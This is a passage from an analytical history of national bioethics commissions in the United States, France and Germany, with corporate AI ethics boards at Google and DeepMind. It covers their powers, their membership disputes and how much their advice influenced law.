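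In 1972 a whistleblower exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study. For forty years the US Public Health Service had observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor Black men in rural Alabama. Its doctors misled the men about the study and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. The health department appointed a panel to investigate, but Capron infers in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (2017) that Congress did not trust the department to handle the problem internally. In July 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created the National Commission.

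The health secretary chose the commission's eleven members. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers could not form a majority. The secretary filled those five places with three doctors and two psychologists, and the other six with three lawyers, two ethicists and someone from public affairs. The health lawyer George Annas complained that the five researchers would dominate anyway. Capron thinks they did not, because the commission departed from the paternalism that was then orthodox in medicine.

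The commission operated within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and an NIH official, Charles Lowe, ran its staff. Within months the members concluded that this arrangement conflicted with their job of judging NIH-funded research, and they asked Lowe to resign. Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, also credits the stable membership, though Gray had worked on the staff and so was not neutral. The members elected their own chairman, the obstetrician Kenneth Ryan, and served until the work was finished. They disagreed deeply about abortion, but they met every month, had dinner together and looked for recommendations they could agree on.

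### The duty to respond

Congress did not let the commission make rules. It gave the health secretary a duty to respond, with deadlines:

1. Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation, the secretary had to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invite comments.
2. Within 180 days of publication, the secretary had to decide whether the recommended action was appropriate.
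3. If it was, the secretary had to act as quickly as feasible. If not, the secretary had to publish the refusal with adequate reasons.

The secretary could still refuse anything, but ignoring a recommendation became illegal.

The commission first took up fetal research. The Act barred the secretary from funding research on living fetuses, except to save the fetus, until the commission made its recommendations, which were due within four months. The commission reported in May 1975, and the department had turned its advice into regulations by that summer. In a 1993 paper, the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, attributed this "startling speed" to the duty to respond. The temporary ban probably helped too, since scientists were waiting to resume their work.

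Later reports led to federal rules on research with prisoners and children. But officials largely ignored the commission's work on psychosurgery (brain surgery to change behaviour). They also proposed rules for research on people in mental institutions but broke the law by never finalising them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the department's duty seemed to work only while the commission existed. After the commission closed in 1978, the department began to ignore this duty.

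### The Belmont Report and the review boards

The Act also told the commission to identify the basic ethical principles for research on people. The members set out three in the Belmont Report, which they named after the conference centre in Maryland where they had discussed it:

- **Respect for persons:** researchers must let people decide for themselves whether to take part, and must protect those who cannot decide. In practice this requires informed consent.
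- **Beneficence:** researchers should avoid harming people and should make the likely benefits as large, and the risks as small, as they can.
- **Justice:** the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly, so researchers may not pick subjects merely because they are poor or easy to control.

The Tuskegee doctors had violated all three principles. They deceived the men, left them ill when a cure existed, and chose them from a poor and segregated community. Other cases are harder, because the principles can conflict and the report does not rank them. Gray judges that the members cared more about finding recommendations they could agree on than about rigorous reasoning. Warnock's committee later made much the same choice.

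Institutional review boards apply the principles to actual experiments. These committees examine proposed studies to protect the people in them, and the 1974 Act required every institution seeking federal health research money to set one up. The commission endorsed this system, and the health department wrote the commission's advice into the regulations that the boards apply. Capron notes that most members of a typical board are researchers. Congress had kept scientists in a minority on the national commission but did not do the same for these local boards.

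This was a binding constraint, because researchers could no longer begin federally funded work on people until a board had approved it. The Food and Drug Administration imposed similar requirements on studies of the products it regulates, and these covered much privately funded research.

### The President's Commission

In 1978 Congress created a successor, the President's Commission, to study medical practice as well as research. The statute, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Duties of Commission* (1995), required every federal agency to respond to the commission's recommendations, a duty that had previously applied only to the health secretary. The Federal Register (1982) published one set of recommendations on behalf of 19 affected agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency. The commission wanted all agencies to adopt the same rules for research on people. The agencies accepted the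 idea but took a decade to issue the shared rules.

Capron, who had been the commission's staff director, calls the duty "less than it seemed". If an agency missed its deadline, only Congress could act. The commission also had a policy of making few specific recommendations to agencies, so the duty rarely applied.

Its most influential reports addressed legislators, judges and doctors instead. *Defining Death* became the basis of a model law that most states enacted, according to PRIM&R's *The History of Bioethics Series*. The commission itself, not Congress, initiated the report on when doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment. Gray found 36 court cases that had cited that report by 1993, three of them in the Supreme Court, and no more than seven for any of the commission's other reports.

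Some reports by the same members, with the same legal powers, had little effect. Gray found no court or regulatory citations of the report on whistleblowing. Capron says federal research offices have failed for four decades to act on compensation for injured research subjects. Institutional design can't explain these differences. Courts needed guidance on dying patients because families were bringing cases, whereas nobody was forcing officials to decide about compensation.

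### How a missing board stopped IVF funding

The Ethics Advisory Board, which the health department set up in 1978, had a different kind of power. Federal rules barred the department from funding any project involving human IVF until the Board had reviewed it and advised whether it was ethically acceptable. The lawyer James Gaither chaired the Board, whose members included a theologian, a philosopher and a department-store executive as well as doctors and researchers.

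In May 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board published *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*. The Board took a middle position on the embryo, which a National Academies volume summarises as profound respect without the full legal and moral rights of a person. On this basis it found research acceptable for up to 14 days after fertilisation, five years before Warnock's committee recommended the same limit.

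The department closed the Board in 1980 without replacing it. Policymakers had confused its work with that of the new President's Commission, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, and Congress had persuaded the department to divert the Board's money to the commission. But the commission held national debates on broad questions and did not review individual grant applications. The rule requiring the Board's review stayed in force, so the department could not fund IVF research. Scientists knew this and held back more than 100 applications they would otherwise have made between 1980 and 1987.

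In 1988 the department promised to revive the Board and published a draft charter. Most commenters were in favour, but no secretary signed the final version. Congress did not remove the requirement until 1993.

A procedure meant to allow some research under supervision had thus become a ban that Congress had never voted for. Opponents of embryo research did not need to persuade the Board, which had already rejected their view, because they benefited as long as nobody appointed its members.

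In 1988 officials wanted advice on transplanting fetal tissue into patients with Parkinson's disease, and without the Board, NIH had to assemble a temporary panel of 21 people. The panel voted 17 to 4 to allow funding with safeguards. The health secretary extended the existing moratorium anyway, and it lasted until President Clinton lifted it in January 1993.

Congress had meanwhile tried to run a commission itself. In 1985 it created the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee under a board of twelve senators and representatives, divided equally between the parties. The board took about two and a half years to choose the committee's 14 members, who first met in September 1988, less than a week before their mandate was due to expire. The committee got an extension but met only once more. The senators on the board, split over abortion, could not agree on a chairman. Congress made the committee's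 funds conditional on filling the post, and the committee expired without issuing a report.

### The embryo panel and the Dickey-Wicker ban

After Congress dropped the review requirement, NIH began receiving applications for embryo research. BioWorld reported that officials were uncomfortable about funding them without guidelines, so NIH convened the Human Embryo Research Panel. In September 1994 the panel recommended federal funding for research on embryos left over from IVF. It also wanted to allow scientists to create embryos for research in limited circumstances, the question on which Warnock's committee had split nine to seven. Hoke's *New Funds Possible for Embryo Research* described a letter of objection that Representative Robert Dornan and about 30 other members of Congress wrote to the NIH director.

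NIH's senior advisory committee unanimously approved the report that December. The President's Council on Bioethics later recounted that Clinton then announced that federal funds should not support creating embryos for research and told NIH not to spend anything on it. Brian and Cook-Deegan say he did so within hours of the approval. They argue that the panel was still useful to Clinton because he could accept many of its recommendations while showing voters that he was more cautious than his advisers. Even if they are right, this is an odd kind of influence, and members who had spent months on the question could reasonably feel that he had undermined them.

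Clinton had left open the possibility of funding research on leftover embryos, but Congress prohibited it in January 1996 by adding the Dickey-Wicker amendment to a spending law. The amendment, named after Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, bars the health department from funding the creation of embryos for research, or research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to serious risk. Congress has renewed it in later spending laws.

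The amendment restricts federal money but does not make any experiment a crime. In 1999 the health department's lawyers decided that it did not cover stem cells already obtained from embryos. A private laboratory could therefore destroy an embryo with its own money, and a federally funded scientist could study the resulting cells.

Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission began work in 1996. When scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in 1997, Clinton asked the commission for advice within 90 days, and it recommended a law against cloning to produce a child. In 2001 it asked for a law to protect participants in both public and privately funded research, according to Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants*. Congress passed neither law. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained in Issues in Science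 and Technology's *Free the National Bioethics Commission* that the commission lacked the long tenure and bipartisan support that would have made it independent.

### Leon Kass and Elizabeth Blackburn

President George W. Bush announced the President's Council on Bioethics in August 2001, in the same speech in which he limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. The council could comment on this policy but had no part in making it. Its chairman was Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who had long opposed human cloning.

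Other commissions had tried hard to reach agreement. Kass thought people would understand an issue better if the council set out the competing moral positions. Brian and Cook-Deegan see value in this and share some of his doubts about agreement for its own sake. Capron replies that a good report can present every view and still reach a conclusion. He recalls that some members of the President's Commission at first thought doctors must never withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but changed their minds during the discussions. Kass's method suits a body that aims to educate the public, but it is less useful to a legislator who has to draft a law.

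In the council's 2002 report on cloning, every member opposed cloning to produce a child. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, and seven would have allowed it under regulation. Congress did not pass a law even against cloning to produce a child, whereas the British Parliament had banned the birth of cloned children within weeks of a court ruling.

Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, was one of the seven. In February 2004 the White House told her it would not keep her on the council. William May, an ethicist who had also disagreed with the majority on research cloning, left at the same time. Bush appointed three new members, and critics said they seemed likely to side with Kass. Blackburn said the council's reports had not represented the science fairly, and that the White House had removed her for her opinions.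 Kass denied any political motive and said the council was moving on to subjects that required different expertise.

Blackburn's term had expired, so the White House broke no rule, and its motive is hard to prove. But the council had few laboratory scientists, and losing one who had publicly dissented damaged its claim to present all sides. The president could drop her because an executive order gave him complete control of the membership. *A Broader Bioethics* warns against treating the Kass council as a special case, since presidents or their appointees had selected the members of every commission. It overlooks the committee that Congress appointed in the 1980s, but it is right that the risk predated the Kass council.

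### The Obama commission and synthetic biology

In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that it had made a bacterium controlled by a chromosome built in the laboratory. President Obama asked his new bioethics commission to report within six months on synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts.

The commission delivered 18 recommendations in December. It proposed "prudent vigilance", meaning that officials should keep reviewing the risks as the field developed. It asked the White House to coordinate existing agencies and to report publicly on progress within 18 months. It rejected the moratorium some environmental groups wanted and saw no need for a new regulator.

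No moratorium, synthetic biology statute or new regulator followed the commission's report. The same would probably have happened without the report, so this outcome should not be counted as the commission's success. The recommendations that asked officials to do something new had no legal force. Obama had created the commission by executive order, and no agency had a duty to respond to it.

In a 2011 report on research with human subjects, the Presidential Commission observed that the government had not responded to earlier recommendations. *Presidential Commission Promotes Reforms* describes how the commission called on regulators to carry out the reforms or explain why not. The law had required roughly the same of the health secretary in 1974.

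### No national commission in 2026

Obama's commission held its last meeting in August 2016, and the United States still had no national bioethics commission in late 2026. In between, the first Trump administration set up a narrower body, an ethics board to review applications for research using fetal tissue. Heidt reported in *NIH Reverses Limits on Human Fetal Tissue Research* that NIH announced in April 2021 that it would no longer convene the board.

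In July 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, proposed a Commission on Human Dignity to advise on artificial intelligence, biotechnology and other new technologies. They argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* that the federal government "lacks a dedicated forum" for questions about these technologies. Experts who spoke to News From The States thought the commission could help but found gaps in the proposal.

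The U.S. Senate's *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026) would correct some earlier weaknesses. Members would serve for five years, and nobody could remove them without cause. They would elect their own chairman, as the National Commission did, and federal agencies would have to give them information on request. Yet the commission would be "advisory only", and no one would have a duty to respond to it. It would also close in October 2032.

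Under the bill, each party would effectively choose six of the 17 members through its leaders in Congress, and the president would choose the other five, giving the president's party 11 seats. Nine members make a quorum, so that party's appointees could meet and vote alone. The bill has no cap on technologists. It instructs members to defend a particular idea of the human person, as "embodied, and endowed with a rational and moral nature", which settles a question they might otherwise have debated.

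### Influence and neglect

Being created by statute helped a commission survive a change of president. The President's Commission continued under Ronald Reagan even after new members had filled eight of its eleven seats. None of the three general commissions that presidents created by executive order lasted a year under a successor. But a statute did not by itself make a commission influential, since Congress also created the committee that produced nothing.

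The duty to respond made the most difference when a commission requested something specific and still existed to notice a refusal, but it was not essential. New York's Task Force on Life and the Law, set up in 1984, had only advisory powers. The Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1993 the state had enacted all of the task force's recommendations in some form. The task force set its agenda with the governor and the health department, and it avoided the subject of abortion. Advisers can be effective without a duty to respond if the government wants their advice, but Obama's commission shows that a president's invitation does not ensure that agencies will act.

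Abortion politics explains much, but not all, of the failures. It caused the congressional committee to collapse and drove the long fight over funding for embryo research. But the National Commission was just as divided over abortion and still produced rules on fetal research within months. Its members had secure appointments and a short deadline, and did not need party leaders to agree on a chairman. The government also neglected compensation for injured research subjects, an issue that had nothing to do with abortion.

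Control of funding had the most uneven effects, because the American restrictions on embryo research applied only to federal money, while Britain licenses the research whoever pays for it. IVF research continued privately, as the Guttmacher Institute notes, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981, the year after the Ethics Advisory Board closed. Clinics could create and discard embryos without a federal licence. The restrictions did not protect embryos as opponents of the research wanted. They also left its supporters without public oversight, because federal grants would have come with federal ethical review.

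## National ethics councils in France and Germany

France has had the same national bioethics council since 1983, while American commissions came and went with presidents and Congresses. President François Mitterrand created the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE) by decree on 23 February 1983, a year after the birth of Amandine, the first French IVF baby, and a few months after British ministers had appointed Warnock's committee. CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026) describes France as having chosen not to leave decisions about what medicine may do to experts alone. The council is only advisory, though, and neither the government nor Parliament is required to respond to it.

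### Members and independence

France's council has 45 unpaid members and a president, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Examen du rapport d'information sur l'évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026). The members include doctors, scientists, philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and two members of parliament. Since 2021 they have also included six representatives of patients, disabled people, families and similar groups. Five seats go to people from France's main religious and philosophical traditions. When the council had 40 members, about a third were doctors and researchers, according to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale.

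The prime minister appoints the CCNE's members by decree, many of them on the proposal of individual ministers. The president of the Republic names the council's president, though parliamentary committees can block the choice by a three-fifths vote. The CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024* says that the council became an independent public institution in 2017. But *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l'année 2024*, by Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz, points out that the council is not on the list of independent authorities that Parliament drew up that year.

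Shortening members' terms has caused more practical trouble than this legal ambiguity. In 2021 Parliament cut the terms from four years to three, so half the seats now come up for renewal every 18 months. Each round of appointments takes months and halts the council's work. The members had asked for shorter terms, but the legislators who evaluated the 2021 law now want to restore the four-year term.

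### How the cycle works

Parliament passed the first French bioethics laws in 1994 and revised them in 2004, 2011, 2013 and 2021. The cycle now has five steps:

1. **Public debates.** The council must organise the États généraux de la bioéthique, a national programme of meetings, hearings and written contributions, before any reform. If no reform is planned, it must still hold them at least every five years.
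2. **A report on the debates.** The council summarises what participants said without taking sides. Parliament's science office, a joint body of deputies and senators, then evaluates the summary, as it did for the previous debates in a session recorded by the Assemblée nationale (2019).
3. **The council's opinion.** The council gives its own view separately. In 2018 its members wondered whether they should do so at all, and decided that they should.
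4. **A bill.** The government drafts it, and Parliament can amend or reject any part. The science office also reports on how the existing law has worked.
5. **A law with a review date.** The 2021 law requires Parliament to re-examine the whole subject within seven years.

The law stays in force if Parliament misses the review date, which it has done every time. The review of the 1994 law was due after five years and took ten. The next two reviews were each two or three years late. Parliament also revised the law in 2013, outside the timetable, replacing a ban on embryo research, which had allowed exceptions, with a licensing system. Because members of parliament introduced that bill, not the government, it passed without the national debates.

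### What the last cycle changed

Opponents of extending fertility treatment attended the 2018 debates in large numbers. Régis Aubry, a member of the council, complained that activists had clogged some meetings by repeating the same arguments, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. A committee of 22 citizens, which was asked to criticise the process and give its own opinion on two subjects, partly offset the activists' influence.

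CCNE's *Contribution du Comité consultatif national d'éthique à la révision de la loi* (2018), published that September, supported fertility treatment for single women and female couples but continued to oppose surrogacy. It also accepted egg freezing without a medical reason, which the council had been reluctant to support a year earlier. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE dit oui à la PMA et aux diagnostics prénataux* (2018) reports that the council's president, Jean-François Delfraissy, said members had looked for majority support, not consensus. Two members published a dissent on fertility treatment and egg freezing, whereas ten had dissented from the council's 2017 opinion.

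The government introduced its bill in July 2019, and it became law on 2 August 2021 after delays during the pandemic. The law opened fertility treatment to single women and female couples, allowed egg freezing for non-medical reasons, and gave people conceived with donated eggs or sperm a right to learn the donor's identity. It also lifted the ban on genetically altering embryos for research and wrote a 14-day limit on embryo culture into French law for the first time.

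After these changes, demand for treatment with donor sperm rose sixfold, and by the end of 2025 women had made more than 60,000 requests to freeze their eggs, although only 18,000 had been able to do so. But the council's influence is hard to separate from the government's wishes, because Emmanuel Macron had supported treatment for all women in his 2017 election campaign. Parliament did not follow the council when the two disagreed. The council had favoured letting a widow use an embryo that she and her husband had frozen, but Parliament kept the ban.

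### The cycle under way in 2026

The council opened new debates in January 2026, which included 330 events with about 20,000 participants, and 118 hearings, according to CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026). The council acknowledged that the participants did not represent the population. It also worked with a committee of 30 people chosen by lot, who met for three sessions of three days each. One of the committee's two questions was whether to let people buy genetic tests freely, according to CESE's *Avis du Comité citoyen des États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026). The committee favoured strictly regulated tests for tracing one's origins, but not for medical purposes. The committee was small, but choosing its members by lot made it much harder for activists to dominate.

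In June the science office presented 80 recommendations of its own. It proposed letting scientists keep embryos beyond 14 days, in stages and by special permission, up to 21 days. This limit was lower than the HFEA's 28 days or the 30 that the Nuffield Council later recommended.

The council then issued Avis 153, which CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* calls a "compass" for the next law. The opinion covers environmental health and the cost of care as well as genetics and reproduction. *Après les Etats généraux de la bioéthique, le CCNE rend son avis* (2026), an article on Gènéthique, a bioethics news site critical of embryo selection, judged the council's thinking unfinished and its proposals at odds with its long-term role. On 4 December the French presidency announced that it intended to appoint the neurobiologist Hervé Chneiweiss as the council's next president, according to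 Gènéthique's *Hervé Chneiweiss, prochain président du CCNE ?* (2026).

France had therefore completed the public part of the cycle by early December 2026, but there was no government bill. The next revision is planned for 2028, after the 2027 elections. The legislators who wrote the science office's report worried that it would be out of date by then.

### Does a timetable protect moral limits?

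A review date requires legislators to return to subjects they would often rather avoid. Britain has substantially revised its Act only once since 1990. With a timetable, opponents also know when they will get a hearing, and they can learn from the debates what the government may propose.

Repeated review leaves every limit open to challenge and makes change more likely. Campaigners who lose in one revision can prepare for the next, and most of the recent changes have relaxed restrictions. But Parliament has kept some limits through every revision since 1994, including the bans on surrogacy and on creating embryos for research, and the 2021 law added a new restriction, the 14-day limit.

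Pressure on the law also continues between scheduled revisions. During the last revision, Parliament refused to allow a test that counts an embryo's chromosomes before transfer. Supporters hope the test will reduce miscarriages. Meanwhile, the national medicines agency had given researchers permission to run a clinical trial of it. The Fondation Jérôme Lejeune, which opposes embryo selection, sued because the law did not permit the test, and a court stopped the trial in 2024. By then 235 couples had joined and 15 children had been born. The researchers had already tested embryos from about ten couples but could not give those couples the results.

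France's highest administrative court confirmed on 25 November 2026 that the trial was illegal. A lawyer for the foundation concluded that research "does not escape democracy" (Gènéthique, *Le Conseil d'Etat confirme l'illégalité d'un essai sur le DPI-A*, 2026). But six weeks before the ruling, eight deputies had introduced a bill to permit the test (Gènéthique, *Nouveau tri génétique in vitro*, 2026). In November the Senate voted to amend the social security budget to let some for-profit clinics store eggs, a service the 2021 law had largely reserved for non-profit centres (Gènéthique, *Conservation des ovocytes par des centres privés à but lucratif, don d'organes*, 2026).

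Stéphane Piednoir, the senator who chairs the science office, had reservations about his colleagues' proposal to allow the embryo test only in trials. He argued that experiments often lead to legalisation. This is a fair description of how legal limits change, but refusing all trials also leaves Parliament without the evidence it said it lacked.

France reviews its bioethics law every seven years, which is too slow for AI. The AI provisions in the 2021 law did little more than require doctors to tell patients when AI was used in their care. OpenAI released ChatGPT 15 months later, and Parliament is not due to revisit the subject until 2028.

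### From bioethics to digital ethics

France extended its council model to AI in 2019 by creating a pilot committee on digital ethics under the CCNE's authority, with the computer scientist Claude Kirchner as director. The committee could draw on the CCNE's reputation and methods, and the two bodies issued joint opinions on subjects such as AI in medical diagnosis.

In 2021 the pilot committee published an opinion on conversational agents, programs that talk with people. It wanted users to know when they were talking to a machine, and developers to limit how much users attributed human qualities to it. It also asked for public debate about "deadbots", which imitate a dead person. In 2023, after a request from the digital minister, the committee published an opinion on generative AI, which produces text or images. One of its recommendations was that developers put hidden marks in AI output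 so that others could identify it as AI-generated.

Gérard Leseul, one of the deputies who evaluated the bioethics law, said that French ethical thinking on AI helped shape the European Union's AI Act. The evidence for this is mixed. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, but the European Commission proposed that rule in April 2021, months before the French opinion. The duty to mark AI output came later, so the 2023 opinion could have contributed to it, although governments and companies elsewhere were discussing the same idea. It is hard to identify any product that a company changed because of either opinion.

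The government replaced the pilot with a permanent committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), in May 2024. CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) called France the first nation to have such a body. But the government did not name Kirchner as the committee's president until February 2025, or appoint its members until September, in the Ministère de l'Économie's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2025). France went almost 16 months without a working digital ethics committee while companies kept releasing new generative models.

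The new committee is also closer to economic policy than the CCNE, since the economy ministry issued the decree appointing its members. Kirchner described ethics as an aid to progress and "quite the opposite of a brake" when CCNEN (2025) announced the appointments. An ethics committee that never acts as a brake will not constrain anyone, though it can still help developers make better products.

### The German Ethics Council

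Germany's council has a firmer legal basis than France's. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's cabinet set up a national ethics council in 2001, and critics objected that the government had bypassed parliament. In 2007 a statute replaced it with the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), which has 26 members. The Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, proposes half of them and the federal government proposes the other half. The Bundestag's president appoints them all. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once. Unlike the French council, the German council may not include serving legislators.

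The German Ethics Council's statute requires it to represent a range of ethical approaches and lets members who disagree explain their views in the published opinion. In 2011 the council considered whether doctors should be allowed to test IVF embryos for genetic disease, after a court ruled that the law did not clearly forbid it. Thirteen members favoured limited permission and eleven wanted a ban, and the opinion gave both groups' arguments. That July the Bundestag permitted testing for couples at high risk of passing on a serious disease or losing the pregnancy. Each couple also needs the approval of an ethics committee.

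A divided opinion like this gives legislators less political cover than a single recommendation, but it reflects the disagreement more accurately. The approach resembles Leon Kass's in the United States, except that the German members also said which law they wanted. Legislators can disregard even a clear majority. In December 2021, 20 of the 24 members who voted supported extending compulsory vaccination against Covid-19. Four months later, the Bundestag rejected a bill that would have required it for people aged 60 and over.

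The German Ethics Council's main work on AI is *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine"), written at the request of the Bundestag's president and published in March 2023. It argues that only human beings can act for reasons and bear moral responsibility, however well a machine imitates them. Its test for any use of AI is whether the technology expands or diminishes people's ability to direct their own lives. A program that helps doctors find tumours may pass this test, but it may fail if doctors rely on it so heavily that they lose the skill to notice its mistakes.

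The council applied this test to medicine, schools, public debate and government administration. It opposed replacing teachers with software, and warned that officials might defer to an algorithm in decisions such as whether a child is at risk. It also suggested creating a public-service alternative to commercial social media platforms. The test is useful because it can be applied to each use of a technology without a verdict on AI as a whole. But "expands" and "diminishes" are matters of degree, so an inspector could not apply the test as easily as the 14-day limit on embryo research.

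No German law or company decision clearly followed from the opinion. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which fits the council's view, but the European Commission had proposed this almost two years before the opinion. The opinion dealt mostly with how people use AI and less with what developers should be allowed to build.

### Advice and enforcement

In biomedicine, both councils advise on laws that public authorities enforce. In France, every embryo research project needs authorisation from the Agence de la biomédecine, which had approved 33 by June 2026. Scientists who use embryonic stem cells need only notify the agency, which can object. In Germany, research that destroys embryos has been a crime since 1991, and scientists need a licence from the Robert Koch Institute, a federal health agency, to import embryonic stem cells.

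The French embryo-testing case shows that a regulator is not always enough, since the medicines agency approved the trial that the courts later stopped. The researchers were bound by a clear statute and by an opponent who could take them to court. Neither council had written a binding rule, but the French one had organised the debates that preceded Parliament's decision.

When the councils published their opinions on AI, no comparable national law backed them. The AI Act has since given European regulators powers over AI companies, but they enforce the Act, not the councils' advice. A French or German recommendation can bind a developer only if legislators adopt it. For the largest models, those legislators are mostly in Brussels, while both councils advise national governments.

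## AI ethics boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon

A company can act on ethical advice immediately, without waiting for a legislature, but it can dismiss its advisers just as quickly. Google, its London subsidiary DeepMind, and Axon, an American maker of police equipment, all created ethics bodies between 2014 and 2019. Google closed its council after nine days. Axon's board persuaded the company to hold back some products, but most of its members resigned after four years.

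### Google's council, 26 March to 4 April 2019

The council grew partly out of protests by Google employees in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images with AI. Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles.

On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Walker (2019) said in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would meet four times that year, starting in April, and that Google would publish a report on the discussions. The members were unpaid, according to Futurism.

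Walker named eight people:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- De Kai, a researcher in language technology
- Joanna Bryson, a specialist in AI and psychology
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- William Burns, a former American diplomat
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

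On Saturday 30 March, Acquisti tweeted that he would not take up his place because he didn't think the council was "the right forum" for him, and he declined to say more.

On Monday 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) reported that they cited tweets in which James opposed the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. They also called her anti-immigrant. They argued that the harms of AI fall unevenly, and that Google should put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions. By 5.30 that afternoon 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019).

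Critics also objected to Gibbens, whose company develops autonomous systems for the defence industry. Less than a year earlier, thousands of Google employees had protested against their employer's work on military drones. Floridi stayed on the council but publicly called the invitation to James "a grave error" and said he had advised Google to remove her.

On Thursday 4 April Google announced that the council "can't function as we wanted" and closed it. More than 2,300 employees had signed the letter by then, according to a tweet from the organisers that Common Dreams (2019) reproduced. The council had never met. Bryson (2019) wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that members had expected to spend their whole first meeting testing Google's draft policy on face recognition.

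### Explanations for the collapse

In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) blamed intolerance and wrote that she had looked forward to testing her thinking against people who disagreed with her. She rejected the charge of bigotry, noting that she was a black woman who had grown up fighting segregation, and accused Google of giving in to "a rage mob".

Bryson, who described herself as a liberal, also thought a politically mixed council was right. Google had told her it wanted people who knew things the company didn't, would say exactly what they thought, and could still listen and change their minds. She believed the members would have tested the policy well and might have agreed on what to do. The American National Commission worked well despite its divisions over abortion, which gives her view some support.

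But Congress had created that commission, whereas Google picked its advisers privately. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, complained in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* that Google had announced the members without explaining how it chose them. Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, criticised Google for not telling members whom they would be working with. Bryson's account is slightly more favourable to Google, because she recalled putting off reading an email that finally named the other members.

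The employees also objected to more than James's conservatism. Some AI systems misidentify transgender people, and she would have been advising on harms to a group whose legal protection she opposed. This is a strong reason to appoint people from the groups most at risk, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone with James's views, because a body that wants moral authority needs acceptance from conservatives too. The signatories could reply that some views should disqualify a person however much political support those views have, but Google's announcement gave no basis for deciding which ones.

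Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, complained instead that the council had only one philosopher, which he compared to a council on AI law with only one lawyer. The comparison assumes that ethicists have the kind of expertise lawyers have, which Warnock denied. More philosophers might have improved the discussion, but they would probably not have pacified the staff.

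Other critics thought the council's lack of power mattered more than its membership. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted any such council to have the authority to reject projects. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any advisory panel blocking what the market demanded. Bryson confirmed that Google had never meant the council to have executive control. A few AI companies have since given trusts or boards voting or veto powers. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) included a more modest proposal, which would have amounted to a voluntary duty to respond. A future board would publish specific recommendations, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why.

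The fight over James closed the council before its lack of power could matter, and giving the council a veto would probably have made that fight fiercer. The critics are more convincing about what would have happened if the council had survived. Four meetings a year leave little time to influence products that engineers change every week, and Google could have ignored any advice it disliked. Employees had no formal authority over the council either, but Google needed its engineers much more than its outside advisers. Employees ended the council in four days, and they had earlier helped to end the Maven contract.

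### DeepMind's ethics board

Google had promised ethical oversight once before, when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology as conditions of the sale. For years, journalists asked who sat on the board, and the companies would not say.

In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a confidential agreement gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might create, meaning a system as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. If so, the board had far more legal power than Google's later council. But the agreement concerned a technology that did not yet exist, and the board published no decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever restrained anyone. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had long campaigned for a more independent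 legal structure and that Google had refused. The founders presumably campaigned for so long because they thought the board did not protect them well enough.

A secret board can't acquire moral authority, whatever its contract allows it to do, because the public has no reason to accept the judgment of people it can't identify on questions it never hears about.

### DeepMind's health reviewers

DeepMind took the opposite approach with its health division, inviting nine public figures in 2016 to examine the division's work with British hospitals and publish their findings. Julian Huppert, a former Liberal Democrat MP, chaired the panel, which included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. Its members could question staff and hire outside experts.

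The reviewers' main subject was Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients for this work. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law by doing so. The reviewers published their first report that same week and criticised the original data agreement as unclear. But *New Scientist* had already revealed the scale of the data sharing in 2016, and only the regulator could make a legal finding.

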